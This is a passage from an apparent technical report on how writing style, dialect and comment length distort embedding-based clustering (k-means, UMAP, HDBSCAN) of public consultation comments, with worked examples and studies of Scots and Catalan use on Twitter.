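Researchers noticed the problem before sentence embeddings were common. *Authorless Topic Models* (Thompson and Mimno, 2018) studied models that ignore word order and look for sets of words that tend to occur in the same documents. An author's favourite words also tend to occur together, so they can form a "topic" that mainly identifies the author. In a collection built from several sources, the strongest patterns may "simply repeat the known structure of the corpus" (Thompson and Mimno, quoted by Fan and colleagues). Thompson and Mimno's remedy worked on the vocabulary, so it doesn't carry over directly to embeddings. Fan and colleagues describe the same pattern in embeddings, where k-means on a mixture of congressional bill summaries and senators' tweets produced clusters dominated by one source.

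*When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (Freyaldenhoven, 2026) connects the two kinds of model mathematically. It treats each document as a mixture of topics, where a topic is a set of probabilities for words. It shows that averages of suitable word vectors preserve these mixtures, so k-means groups documents with similar mixtures. A topic in this sense does not have to be a subject. By extension, Glasgow dialect could count as a topic, and Billy's comment would be a mixture of dialect and bus fares. The result applies to averaged word vectors, an older and simpler method than the sentence embeddings in current tools.

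Freyaldenhoven also proves that if documents lie tightly enough around a few common mixtures, k-means will stay at the grouping by mixture once it reaches it. But other groupings can be stable too. In the worked example, both the stance split and the dialect split are stable, so the starting centres can determine which one k-means returns. Running k-means several times and keeping the result with the lowest J selects the split that removes more variance, which may be the dialect split.

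Freyaldenhoven's own application grouped 363 American metropolitan areas into recognisable economic types, such as energy and resource extraction. A language model wrote all the descriptions of the areas, so their style probably varied little, whereas participants in a consultation write in different styles.

Icard, Zve and colleagues varied style and topic separately in *Embedding Style Beyond Topics*. They used Raymond Queneau's 73 versions of one anecdote, each in a different style, and 73 news items that Félix Fénéon wrote in one style on many topics. GPT-4o then rewrote Queneau's texts in Fénéon's style and Fénéon's texts in Queneau's styles. For twelve embedding models, in French and English, the team reduced the vectors to two dimensions and measured how far texts lay from the centre of their set.

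Topic usually had a larger effect than style. Fénéon's originals were more scattered than Queneau's for nine of the twelve models in French and eleven in English. When topics varied, mixing styles increased the scatter for every model in both languages. The results were less consistent when all the texts told the same anecdote, a case closer to a consultation on one proposal. Mixing styles then increased the scatter for eight models in French, but in English it significantly reduced the scatter for six, including OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small.

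Texts can also scatter without shifting in the same direction. Each of Queneau's versions has its own style, so the 73 changes may point in many directions and never form a group. The team's k-means test is more relevant. With k set to four, the clusters matched the four sets of texts moderately well, with average scores of about 0.6 out of 1. Two of those sets tell the same anecdote, so topic can't explain any separation between them. Style may explain it, but so may length or other traces of GPT-4o's rewriting.

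A follow-up, *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026), used 96 versions of another bus journey and had three language models rewrite them in the styles of Proust, Céline and Yourcenar. In a two-dimensional plot of one model's vectors, the three sets of rewrites overlapped substantially. The imitations of Céline, whose prose uses a spoken register and nonstandard forms, stood apart the most. Of these comparisons, this is the closest to Billy's case, but it relies on how one plot looks. Across thirteen embedding models, style features correlated only weakly with scatter in the rewrites, at most 0.175. The highest correlation was for how often a text names people, places and organisations, which is arguably part of its content.

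## How comment length affects where a comment lands

Length varies more than most features of style within a single consultation. One resident may type a line on a phone while another attaches a two-page letter, and their comments may end up in different parts of the map even if both oppose a fare rise for the same reason. This can happen because the model averages over more words in the letter, because the letter contains several opinions, or because the letter is too long for the model and the software cuts off the end.

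### Averaging over more words

An embedding model computes a vector for every token. Many models use mean pooling, which averages those vectors to get the embedding of the whole text. If token vectors were independent draws from one distribution, the average of n of them would scatter around the distribution's mean in proportion to 1/√n. At one token per word, 10-word comments would scatter about 4.5 times (√20) as widely as 200-word ones. Long comments would therefore gather near the mean and short ones would lie further out, regardless of content.

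Real token vectors aren't independent. The model computes each one from the surrounding words as well as from the token itself, so all the token vectors in a comment about bus fares have something in common. If two token vectors from the same comment have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the mean is proportional to

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

The second term shrinks as the comment grows, but the first doesn't. With ρ at 0.2, the ratio of 4.5 drops to 1.17. The first term also makes the embedding useful, because it reflects what the comment is about.

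Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, measured the effect on 20,000 comments of at least 150 words from two political forums on Reddit. They cut each comment to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words and computed the average cosine similarity between comments at each length. The last column of the table converts those averages into scatter, the square root of one minus the average similarity.

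| Model | Average similarity, 10 words | Average similarity, 150 words | Scatter at 10 words relative to 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.904 | 0.968 | 1.7 times |
| BGE | 0.452 | 0.612 | 1.2 times |
| mpnet | 0.125 to 0.151 at all lengths | 0.125 to 0.151 at all lengths | about the same |

Under independence, the ratio would be 3.9. BGE and mpnet are embedding models trained to compare texts, while DeBERTa-v3 is a language model without that training. BGE still shows a clear effect, so this training doesn't guarantee protection. Some of the effect may come from content, because the first ten words of a comment often don't include its point.

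Repeating a text makes it longer without changing its content. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics*, tuned a small model, MiniLM, on pairs of short questions and then repeated texts 100 times. The similarity between "what is NLP?" and "what is computer vision?" rose from 0.06 to 0.42. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token's vector draws on the others. Repetition multiplies the words but not the special token at the start of the text, so the words receive a larger share of the attention, and the main topic words gain most. Plain averaging can't explain the rise, because repeating a list of vectors doesn't change its average.

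MiniLM without the tuning showed the opposite pattern, and Xiao and colleagues conclude that a model's behaviour depends on the range of lengths in its training data. Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Length-Induced Embedding Collapse in PLM-based Models*, also attribute the crowding of long texts to attention, which they say smooths out differences between tokens more strongly in longer texts.

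Longer comments may also carry a stronger signal of style. *AuthBench* (2026) tests how well models match texts by author. On a measure of how often a correct match appears among the first five results, the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 0.157 on short documents and 0.504 on extra-long ones. Some of this gain may come from subject matter, because longer texts also give more clues about an author's usual subjects. But a style shift shared across comments would still show up more clearly in long ones, because one-off word choices partly average out.

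Differences in length don't necessarily produce separate clusters. If comments come in every length from ten words to a thousand, the differences may only stretch the cloud of points. Separate clusters are more likely when most comments are either very short or very long. After Liu and Shu subtracted the average vector from the DeBERTa embeddings, the average similarity was 0.337 among ten-word texts, 0.026 among forty-word texts and 0.321 among 150-word texts. They interpret this to mean that very short and very long comments each occupy their own region.

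### Comments with several opinions

Long comments also tend to express more ideas, and Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pooling and Semantic Shift* that this matters more than length. They lengthened sentences by repeating them, adding the sentences that followed in the original text, or adding random sentences from the same collection. When they made sentences from scientific abstracts ten times longer, adding random sentences reduced the average distance between embeddings about three times as much as repetition did.

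Gao and colleagues also checked whether each sentence still had the same nearest neighbour. It almost always did when they repeated the sentence, but adding one other sentence lowered the match rate to about 0.7, and adding more lowered it further. The main results come from the model bge-large, but the paper reports the same pattern for other models.

They also prove a formula for the simple case in which a text's embedding is the average of its sentence embeddings, rescaled to length 1. If a text has k sentences and the average cosine similarity between them is c, the average similarity between the whole text and its sentences is

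√[1 − (1 − c)(k − 1)/k]

Suppose a comment's embedding is the average of its sentences' embeddings, and a resident writes one sentence against the fare rise and one about late buses, with a similarity of 0.5 between them. The comment then has a similarity of 0.87 to each sentence, so it lies halfway between the people who complain only about fares and those who complain only about delays. K-means puts it in only one group, so an official who reads only the other group won't see it. If the comment contained five opinions, each pair with a similarity of 0.5, its similarity to each would drop to 0.77. Real models process the whole text at once instead of averaging sentences, but in a test with bge-large, the distances had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the predicted ones.

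An opinion that takes up little of a comment has even less influence. If a comment has nine near-identical sentences about fares and one about a missing route, and the two opinions again have a similarity of 0.5, the route sentence raises the comment's similarity to the missing-route opinion only from 0.50 to 0.58.

*ALEE* (2026), a more recent study covering many languages, had similar results. It tests whether embedding models can detect a change of meaning in a single sentence. Averaged across models, accuracy was 15.4% lower for paragraphs than for single sentences in one collection and 16.0% lower in another. A "not" in the middle of a long letter is therefore likely to change the letter's embedding less than a "not" in a one-line comment would change that comment's.

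### Text beyond the model's limit

Every embedding model has a maximum number of tokens, and the software usually cuts off any text beyond it. It may do so without a warning, as *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports for a Google model with a limit of 2,048 tokens. Some popular models have much lower limits. Treny Ortega (2026), in *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?*, embedded the titles and abstracts of 500,000 scientific publications. Under the standard settings, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 truncated 49.58% of the texts at 256 tokens, and all-mpnet-base-v2 truncated 20.16% at 384. So the model that was least sensitive to length in Liu and Shu's test would still leave out the end of a long letter.

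The rewrites in Adeola's benchmark average 1.22 tokens per word, and at that rate the 256-token cutoff falls after about 210 words. Yang found an extra 0.07 tokens per word in African American English tweets, which would move the cutoff about 11 words earlier. A comment written in dialect could therefore lose slightly more text than a standard English comment of the same length.

Combining all of a participant's comments into one document makes truncation more likely. *The study of short texts in digital politics* (2025) reports this problem with BERTopic, a program for grouping texts that uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2 by default. The model could process single tweets, but many documents that combined a legislator's tweets were too long. Embedding each comment separately and averaging the vectors avoids this problem but still mixes the participant's opinions.

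How much truncation matters depends on whether the map is meant to show topics or stances. *Beyond Token Limits* (2025) tested classifiers that assign policy topics to documents and found no significant difference between limits of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. The first 512 tokens were often enough to identify the topic. This is somewhat reassuring for a broad survey of topics. But a resident may well name the topic in the first line, spend a page on personal history and say only at the end whether the fare should go up, in which case truncation would keep the topic but remove the stance.

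### Longer rewrites in FOF-Bench

The benchmark in *Focus On Facts* tests more directly whether length separates texts with the same content. For each item, Adeola took the original's similarity to the faithful rewrite and subtracted its similarity to the near-copy. If this margin is negative, the model placed the near-copy closer to the original.

For the untuned model, the average margin was −0.119 in the quarter of items whose rewrites expanded least (to less than 3.56 times the original's length) and −0.217 in the quarter whose rewrites expanded most (to at least 6.70 times). The correlation between margin and expansion was −0.425, so expansion accounts for about 18% of the variation in margins. The near-copies are about as long as the originals, so the trend presumably arises because rewrites land farther from the originals as they get longer. A one-line objection and a letter making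 the same point can easily differ this much in length.

Mean pooling can't be the direct cause, because this model uses the final token's vector as the embedding. Truncation may contribute, since 16.8% of the rewrites exceed the model's limit of 1,024 tokens and Adeola did not calculate the untuned model's correlation without them. Longer rewrites also contain more embellishment, and the language model that wrote them had more chances to change a fact. Length doesn't explain the whole preference for near-copies, because the margin was already negative in the least expanded quarter.

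Training on examples of different lengths can largely remove the penalty. After Adeola fine-tuned the model to place the expanded rewrites close to their originals, the correlation was −0.021. But fine-tuning could not recover text cut off by the model's input limit. The tuned model ranked the faithful rewrite first in 30.2% of the items that fitted within the limit and in 22.9% of those that did not.

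### What comment length may reflect

The effect of length would be mostly noise if length were unrelated to who is writing. One reason to expect a relation is that different groups may use different submission channels, and the channel can affect length. Among the channels Hiroshima offered, X limits the length of most posts, letters have no such limit, and a telephone comment is as long as the call-taker's notes. *When Models Disagree* (2026), a study of comments to a US government agency, sampled typed comments and attached documents separately. Attachments are probably longer on average and may come more often from organisations, but the study doesn't compare their lengths.

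The links between comment length and education, fluency and device are more speculative, and none of the studies above measured them. People writing in a second language may keep to what they can say with confidence, and people typing on a phone may stop sooner. People who write reports for a living may find a long submission easy, but inexperienced writers may need more words to make a point, so it isn't obvious whether writing experience makes comments longer or shorter.

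Liu and Shu show that a change in the length of one political group's comments can look like a change in what its members say. An earlier study by Liu reported that conservative users' comments became more alike after late 2022, compared with the previous trend, while liberal users' comments changed much less. The conservative users' average comment length had dropped from 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then levelled off. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, from any group or month, 81% of the reported difference between the groups remained.

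This finding concerned a trend rather than a map. A classifier that used only length to separate left from right scored 0.51, where guessing scores 0.5. A group's average length can therefore distort a comparison even when length is almost useless for predicting an individual's politics.

### Limiting or adjusting for length

A character limit at collection, such as the 140 characters Polis allows for a statement, prevents truncation and leaves little room for several opinions. But it also makes people leave out reasons and conditions, such as supporting the rise only if under-18s travel free. This affects people who find it hard to write concisely more than others. Length can also still affect where comments within the limit land. In Liu and Shu's test, BGE was sensitive to length even among short texts.

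Splitting long comments after collection keeps all the words and can give each opinion its own position. But a sentence such as "That would finish me" means little when separated from the one before it. A rule that discards very short pieces, as *TBDFiltering* does with those under 50 tokens, could also delete a one-line conclusion. Gao and colleagues propose splitting where the meaning shifts, which should keep related sentences together. Splitting also gives more dots to people who write at length, so their views count for more unless the pipeline gives each piece less weight.

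Liu and Shu controlled for length by comparing comments only with others of similar length. They sorted comments into five bands, with boundaries at 15, 28, 47 and 86 words, measured similarity within each band and averaged the results. The apparent difference between conservatives and liberals was then no longer statistically significant under any of the three models. This approach is harder to use for building a map, because clustering each band separately produces five maps that someone then has to match up. Thirty people who share a view would be split into groups of about six, and a short comment would never be compared with a long letter that makes the same point.

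Regressing length out keeps everyone on one map. For each coordinate of the embedding, the analyst estimates how it changes with the logarithm of the word count, then subtracts the predicted part:

adjusted x = x − b(log w − average log w)

Here x is the comment's vector, w is its word count and b holds the estimated slope for each coordinate. How much there is to subtract depends on the model. *SPARTA* (2025) found that one coordinate of the embedding model SONAR had a correlation of −0.956 with length over 790 texts. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) reports no such coordinate in another model and concludes that length alone is unlikely to shift cosine similarity much. However, its correlations between coordinates and length had a standard deviation of about 0.2. Chance would produce about 0.015 with 4,410 independent examples, so the effect of length may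 be spread over many coordinates. The regression covers every coordinate, so it can also remove a spread-out signal.

This adjustment removes only linear effects of length on a comment's position, so short comments may still scatter more widely than long ones. It can also remove differences of opinion. Suppose every opponent of the fare rise wrote 100 words and every supporter wrote 20. The regression would then erase the entire difference between the two groups' average vectors. Real comments never divide this neatly, but if angry opponents write more, the regression will remove some of their disagreement along with the effect of length.

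A seemingly simpler correction, subtracting the collection's average vector and rescaling the results to length 1, can amplify noise in texts close to the average. Little of such a text's vector remains after the subtraction, and rescaling magnifies what remains, including the noise. Liu and Shu tried this correction on 293 short stories from an experiment in which writers who received an idea from an AI system had produced more similar stories than writers who received none. After the correction, the stories written with AI help appeared less similar than the others under all three models.

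## How UMAP and HDBSCAN treat unusually written comments

UMAP and HDBSCAN work from each comment's nearest neighbours, so a dozen unusually written comments can form an island on the map or fall outside every group. The outcome depends on how many people write alike and on a few settings. K-means rarely gives so few comments a centre of their own, because it compares splits of the whole collection.

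### How UMAP ties comments to their neighbours

UMAP first uses the full vectors to build a network of weighted ties between comments. It then looks for a layout that keeps strongly tied comments close together. McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, define the weight of the tie from a comment to each of its k nearest neighbours as

w = exp(−max(0, d − ρ)/σ)

Here d is the distance to that neighbour and ρ is the distance to the comment's nearest neighbour. The program sets σ for each comment so that the comment's k weights add up to log₂ k. For the nearest neighbour, d equals ρ, so the weight is 1 no matter how far away that neighbour is.

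This scaling removes much of the information about how isolated a comment was. The table shows two invented comments with five neighbours each. The second comment is three times as far from its neighbours as the first is from its own, but both comments have the same weights.

| Comment | Distances to its five nearest neighbours | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| In a crowded area | 0.20, 0.22, 0.24, 0.26, 0.28 | 1, 0.60, 0.36, 0.22, 0.13 |
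| Isolated | 0.60, 0.66, 0.72, 0.78, 0.84 | 1, 0.60, 0.36, 0.22, 0.13 |

UMAP then combines the weights of each tie's two directions, w₁ and w₂, into a single weight, w₁ + w₂ − w₁w₂. A tie with a weight of 1 in one direction keeps that weight even if the other comment has closer neighbours and no tie back. Weaker ties become stronger when they are mutual, so two weights of 0.60 combine into 0.84. An isolated comment has few mutual ties, so it may still end up at the edge of a group, but it can look like an ordinary member on the map.

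For the layout, UMAP minimises

C = Σ [w log(w/v) + (1 − w) log((1 − w)/(1 − v))]

The sum runs over pairs of comments, and v is the strength of tie implied by their distance on the map, close to 1 for comments that are side by side and approaching 0 as they move apart. The first part of the sum is large when strongly tied comments lie far apart, and the second is large when weakly tied or untied comments lie close together. Once two untied comments are well apart, moving them further barely changes C, so the width of the gap between two islands is a poor guide to how much their comments differ.

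*Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray, 2021) describes DensMAP, a variant of UMAP that also tries to preserve how densely points were packed in the original embedding space. DensMAP should therefore make isolated comments easier to spot.

### One unusual comment and a dozen

UMAP's scaling can help when only one participant writes unusually. In the toy model where style outweighs stance, Billy's squared distance is 16 to Ann and 20 to Clare. His style adds 16 to both distances, so Ann is still his nearest neighbour and UMAP gives him a full-strength tie to her, whereas k-means with two groups left him in a group by himself.

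This stops working when other people write like Billy. In the same model, someone who writes in his dialect but supports the fare rise is at a squared distance of only 4 from him, so they replace Ann as his nearest neighbour.

Suppose 12 residents write in the same dialect. Each of the 12 is 0.20, 0.21 and so on up to 0.30 away from the other 11, and 0.50 away from everybody else. The formula for w then gives the share of each one's total tie weight that goes to people outside the group.

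| Neighbours per comment (k) | Share of tie weight going outside the dozen |
|---|---|
| 10 | none |
| 15 | 0.02% |
| 50 | 4% |
| 100 | 14% |

With 10 or 15 neighbours, almost nothing pulls the 12 comments towards the rest, so UMAP is likely to draw them as an island, whatever opinions they express about the fare rise. With 100, the pull towards comments written in other styles is noticeable. McInnes and colleagues explain that a small number of neighbours captures fine detail but tends to break the data into many small pieces, while a large number captures the broad structure but averages the detail away. A small group with a distinctive opinion is also fine detail, so a setting that merges the dialect comments with the rest may merge that group too.

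Islands can also appear by chance. McInnes and colleagues warn that UMAP may produce structure from noise, especially with small samples. They also advise care with fewer than 500 points, because UMAP's time-saving shortcuts can lead to worse layouts. Local consultations, such as Iwate's survey of pupils, are often this small.

### How HDBSCAN separates clusters from noise

McInnes and Healy (2017), in *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering*, distinguish between partitioning, which puts every point in a group, and clustering, which may leave some points out. K-means partitions. HDBSCAN looks for dense regions and leaves out points that don't belong to one. The documentation of hdbscan, a Python program for the method, explains it in roughly these steps:

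1. For each comment, the program finds the core distance, which is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. This is small in a crowded area and large for an isolated comment. The setting for k is called min_samples and is separate from UMAP's number of neighbours.
2. It replaces the distance between every two comments with their mutual reachability distance, defined below. This pushes isolated comments further away from all the others.
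3. It joins all the comments with a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every comment.
4. It cuts the links in order, longest first, so that the tree breaks into smaller and smaller pieces. If a cut separates fewer comments than the minimum cluster size, they simply drop out and the larger piece continues as the same cluster. If both pieces are big enough, they become two new clusters. The record of these splits is the condensed tree.
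5. It gives each cluster in the condensed tree a stability score and selects the most stable ones that don't overlap.

The mutual reachability distance between comments a and b is

d_mreach(a, b) = max{core(a), core(b), d(a, b)}

Two comments therefore count as close only if they are near each other and both have enough other comments nearby. The stability of a cluster is

Σ (λ_p − λ_birth)

where λ is 1 divided by the distance at which a cut happens. The cluster appears at λ_birth, and comment p leaves it at λ_p, either by dropping out or because the cluster splits. A cluster scores highly if it has many members and they stay together over a wide range of distances. If its score is higher than the combined score of the clusters inside it, the program selects it, and otherwise it selects the smaller ones. Any comment that isn't in a selected cluster gets the label −1, which means noise.

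When HDBSCAN runs after UMAP, it measures all these distances in UMAP's output, which has lost much of the information about how isolated a comment is.

### Twelve comments and forty

Suppose the minimum cluster size is 15. According to hdbscan's *Frequently Asked Questions*, min_samples defaults to the same value, so a comment's core distance is its distance to its 15th nearest neighbour. Suppose also that UMAP places two groups of 150 comments in standard English 8 units apart at their closest. Comments in an unusual dialect lie 5 units from the first group and further from the second. In any group with more than 15 members, mutual reachability distances between neighbours are about 1.

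If there are 12 dialect comments, each has only 11 others like it, so its 15th neighbour is a standard comment about 5 units away. The mutual reachability distance between any two dialect comments is therefore also about 5, so HDBSCAN treats them as no closer to each other than to the first group, however close they are on the map. When HDBSCAN cuts the link of length 8, the two large groups separate and the 12 stay attached to the first. They drop out of that group at a distance of about 5, after it has become a cluster, so they receive its label with a low membership strength.

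If the 12 comments were instead 10 units from both large groups, they would drop out before those groups separated, so they would belong to neither and become noise. Whether they join a group or become noise therefore depends on how their distance from the large groups compares with the gap between those groups, and not directly on what the 12 people think.

If there are 40 dialect comments, the 15th neighbour of each is another dialect comment, and the core distance is about 1. At a distance of 5, the 40 split from the first group, and both pieces are larger than the minimum cluster size. The combined cluster existed only between distances of 8 and 5, so its stability is 190 × (1/5 − 1/8), or about 14. The two pieces last from 5 down to 1, and their stabilities add up to 190 × (1 − 1/5), or 152. HDBSCAN therefore selects the two pieces, and the dialect comments get their own cluster.

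Forty comments are enough for a separate cluster but don't guarantee one. If the dialect comments were only 1.1 units from the first group, the combined cluster would score about 149 and the two pieces about 17, so HDBSCAN would keep them together. With these numbers, the dialect group gets its own cluster only if the gap is more than about 1.8 units.

Changing the minimum cluster size changes both outcomes:

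| Minimum cluster size | 12 dialect comments | 40 dialect comments |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | can form a cluster | can form one or more clusters |
| 10 | can form a cluster | can form a cluster |
| 15 | join another group or become noise | can form a cluster |
| 50 | join another group or become noise | join another group or become noise |

Raising the minimum cluster size until a cluster of dialect comments disappears removes the misleading label, but it doesn't group those comments by opinion, and it can remove other clusters too. In an example from the hdbscan documentation, raising the minimum from 30 to 60 left only two clusters. Some of the lost clusters probably had more than 60 members, but min_samples had also risen to 60, so many more points counted as isolated. Lowering min_samples brought some of the clusters back. With a lower min_samples, the 12 comments could drop out together instead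 of one by one, but they would still be too few to form a cluster.

### Measured noise rates

HDBSCAN often labels a large part of a collection as noise. EVoC's *Performance benchmarks* compare EVoC, a clustering program that combines versions of UMAP and HDBSCAN, with k-means and with UMAP followed by HDBSCAN. The text test used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from 1990s discussion groups, some of them very short or off topic. Over 32 runs, both EVoC and UMAP followed by HDBSCAN clustered between about 50% and 75% of the posts and left the rest as noise.

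K-means clustered every post but matched the original newsgroups less well. But the benchmark excluded posts labelled as noise from its accuracy scores, so a method could score better by leaving out the posts that were hardest to place. On a combined score that also rewarded clustering more of the posts, the three methods were much closer and their results overlapped. EVoC's developers say they would rather leave difficult points out than force them into clusters. That makes sense for exploring a large archive, but in a consultation it means leaving out comments that residents wrote to the government.

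In the forum question *I am running Bert topic with default options*, a BERTopic user reported that 13,573 texts, each one short sentence, ended up as noise. The largest topic had 1,593 texts. This shows that default settings can go badly wrong on short texts, but not how often they do, because one user's collection may be unusual.

The amount of noise also depends on how the pipeline reduces the vectors' dimensions. GDELT Project's *Visualizing An Entire Day Of Global News Coverage*, an undated test, embedded a sample of 350,000 news articles, reduced the vectors' dimensions in several ways, and ran HDBSCAN on the results with a minimum cluster size of 5. The reduction methods included principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most, and t-SNE, an older layout method.

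| Dimension reduction before HDBSCAN | Articles left as noise | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PCA to 10 dimensions | 261,038 | 75% |
| UMAP to 10 dimensions | 142,510 | 41% |
| UMAP to 2 dimensions | 123,621 | 35% |
| UMAP to 10 dimensions, then t-SNE to 2 | 59,039 | 17% |

The articles and their embeddings were the same each time, so whether more than half of the collection counted as noise depended on a choice made before clustering. The drop from 75% to 41% fits with UMAP pulling isolated texts towards their neighbours, although PCA and UMAP also differ in other ways. Less noise isn't necessarily better, since some of the extra clusters may be the kind of constellation that McInnes and colleagues warn about.

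Even with identical settings, results can change from run to run because UMAP uses random sampling. The GDELT Project used UMAP twice to reduce the same 10,000 articles to 10 dimensions. HDBSCAN then labelled 4,406 articles as noise after one run and 4,072 after the other. At least 334 articles changed status, and probably more, since changes in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. Two runs with PCA gave identical counts, which suggests that the variation came from UMAP rather than HDBSCAN.

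Fixing the random seed makes a map reproducible, but another seed might have put Billy in a different group. Running the pipeline with several seeds and counting how often each comment changes group gives a better idea of which placements to trust.

None of these tests reports noise rates by dialect or fluency. The mechanism gives a reason to expect higher rates for people who write in a way that few others do, but the overall figures can't confirm this. An overall noise rate of 40% could mean 40% for every group, or 38% for most people and 80% for a small minority. To find out, researchers could label how each comment is written and count the noise in each category, repeating this over several seeds. They would also have to account for length and subject, since a comment may become noise because it is very short or makes a point that nobody else makes.

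### What happens to comments outside the clusters

BERTopic's default minimum topic size is 10 documents, so 12 dialect comments could form a topic. BERTopic puts comments labelled as noise in topic −1, which its documentation advises users to ignore in most cases. If an official follows this advice, a resident whose comment was labelled as noise has no effect on the topics or their labels.

BERTopic's documentation also warns that UMAP can make results differ between runs, and suggests that users run the model several times until they find topics that suit them. A team that does this with a consultation could end up choosing the map that best fits what it already believed.

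The program also has a function that assigns noise comments to existing topics without moving the others. Every comment then has a topic, but style can affect the grouping again. Suppose the function compares each noise comment with the average vector of each topic. If no topic contains much dialect, Billy's style makes his comment about equally distant from all of them, and it is placed by its content. But if one topic already contains many comments in dialect, its average is closer to Billy's comment, which may be moved there regardless of his view.

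EVoC has a lower threshold. Its *User Guide* gives a default minimum size of 5 for the finest clusters, along with 15 neighbours and a min_samples of 5. EVoC returns up to 10 layers, from fine to coarse, and the finest usually have the most noise. A comment left unclustered in a fine layer may therefore have a cluster in a coarser one, so it is worth checking more than one layer. A separate noise setting runs from 0 to 1 and defaults to 0.5. According to the EVoC source code, low values cluster more of the data but less accurately, while high values discard more of it as noise.

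These defaults matter for consultations because a newer Polis pipeline also groups text. *Polis 2.0 Pipeline*, a notebook that runs it on a Polis conversation, embeds participants' statements, groups them with EVoC and displays them with UMAP. An unusually written statement can therefore be labeled as noise or appear in an odd place on the map, which isn't a risk when Polis groups participants by their votes.

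Kouchou AI's main map assigns every opinion to a group, so none are left out as noise. nishio's page on the tool's release mentions detailed parameter settings but gives no default values. The function that picks out dense clusters may be more likely to pick out copied text, because density depends partly on similar wording. Forty copies of a campaign letter would form a very dense cluster, but 40 comments that make the same point in different words might not. The release announcement lists a planned defence against "majority attack", presumably an attempt to flood a consultation with comments from one side. This could reduce the advantage of copied letters but wouldn't help the 40 people who wrote their own comments.

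Replacing HDBSCAN with k-means, which BERTopic allows, also assigns everyone to a group. But as McInnes and Healy point out, a partition doesn't show whether a point fits badly or the data has no clear groups. A team that uses HDBSCAN could instead list the unassigned comments beside the map and state how many there are, so that officials know how much they have left to read.

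## Whether dialect and register carry information about opinion

The worked examples so far have either given people who write in a dialect the same mix of opinions as everyone else or made all of them opponents of the fare rise. Real groups usually fall somewhere in between. How badly a cluster based on style misleads an official depends on how style relates to stance, and there are four main possibilities:

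- Style can be unrelated to stance. If people who write like Billy split for and against in the same proportions as everyone else, a dialect cluster gives no information about opinion on the rise.
- Style and stance can both depend on people's circumstances. If a dialect is common in a district where most people take the bus to early shifts, its speakers may share a view of fares because of the shifts.
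- People can choose a style to express an allegiance. A resident who normally writes to officials in standard English might write in Scots to make a point about who should run the buses.
- Dialect grammar can change the claim itself. In African American English, "the bus be late" means that the bus is usually late, while "the bus late" means that it is late now.

Grammar of this last kind is part of a comment's content. An editor who turns "the bus be late" into "the bus is late" changes a complaint about the service into a remark about one bus. Misreading negative concord, where several negative words express a single negation, can do more harm. "I don't want no fare rise" opposes the rise, but a reader who lets the two negatives cancel out will record support. Readers need to know the dialect to understand the claim, but the dialect's grammar doesn't make the writer any more or less likely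 to oppose the rise. The section on claim extraction covers how often language models make such mistakes.

### Scots and Catalan on Twitter

Two studies of independence referendums measured how closely language use correlates with stance. Shoemark and colleagues (2017) compared how often Twitter users on each side of the 2014 Scottish referendum mixed Scots words into their English. Stewart, Pinter and Eisenstein (2018), in *Sí o no, ¿què penses?*, applied the same approach to Catalonia's 2017 referendum and compared their results with the Scottish ones.

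Stewart and colleagues collected 11,670 tweets with hashtags about the referendum, along with other tweets by the same people. They counted users as supporters of independence if at least 75% of their tweets with a partisan hashtag had a pro-independence one, and as opponents if at most 25% did. They then used software to identify each tweet as Catalan or Spanish, and averaged the share of tweets in Catalan over the users on each side.

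| | Scots, 2014 | Catalan, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate among supporters, all tweets | 1.44% | 27.7% |
| Rate among opponents, all tweets | 0.73% | 5.9% |
| Referendum tweets compared with the same users' other tweets | 0.15 points lower | 3.3 points higher |

The Catalan rates are much higher partly because they count whole tweets, while Scots usually appears as single words within English. In both places, supporters used the local language more, about twice as much in Scotland and nearly five times as much in Catalonia. But at a Scots rate of 1.44%, one short comment would usually not indicate its writer's stance.

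The difference in Catalan use is large, but it would be a poor guide to individuals' opinions. In tweets with a partisan hashtag, the Catalan share was 31.4% for 713 supporters and 6.1% for 242 opponents. If each user had posted one tweet, as most did, supporters would have written about 94% of the Catalan tweets but also 68% of the Spanish ones. A user who wrote in Spanish was still probably a supporter, because most users in the sample were supporters and most supporters wrote in Spanish.

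The last row of the table bears on why language and stance go together. If people used Scots to signal their politics, they would probably use more of it in tweets about the referendum, but they used slightly less. That fits better with habit or shared circumstances. Catalan was more common in referendum tweets, which looks more like a choice. However, Stewart and colleagues found no significant increase when they compared referendum tweets only with other tweets that had hashtags, and they found less Catalan in replies than in tweets with hashtags. People may have chosen Catalan for tweets meant for a wide audience, whatever the topic. The researchers also had too little location data to limit the study to Catalonia, so some of the opponents may have written in Spanish because they lived elsewhere in Spain and knew no Catalan.

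*Relationship between ideology and language in the Catalan independence context* (Atienza-Barthelemy, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study that describes the people between the two camps in more detail. It used 36 million tweets from autumn 2017 and placed each user on a scale from −1 (against independence) to 1 (for it) according to whom the user retweeted, starting from 323 influential accounts with known positions. A second scale measured each user's language, from only Spanish to only Catalan, and the rank correlation between the two scales was 0.46. Some of that correlation may come from the method, because retweeting a politician moved a user's scores towards both the politician's position and the politician's language.

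Among the more active users, Atienza-Barthelemy and colleagues found three groups, centred at about −0.7 (opponents), 0.2 and 0.6 (supporters) on the opinion scale. The middle group was closer in opinion to the supporters but, like the opponents, wrote almost entirely in Spanish. Grouping these users by language would therefore put the middle group with the opponents, even though language and opinion correlate fairly strongly across the whole population.

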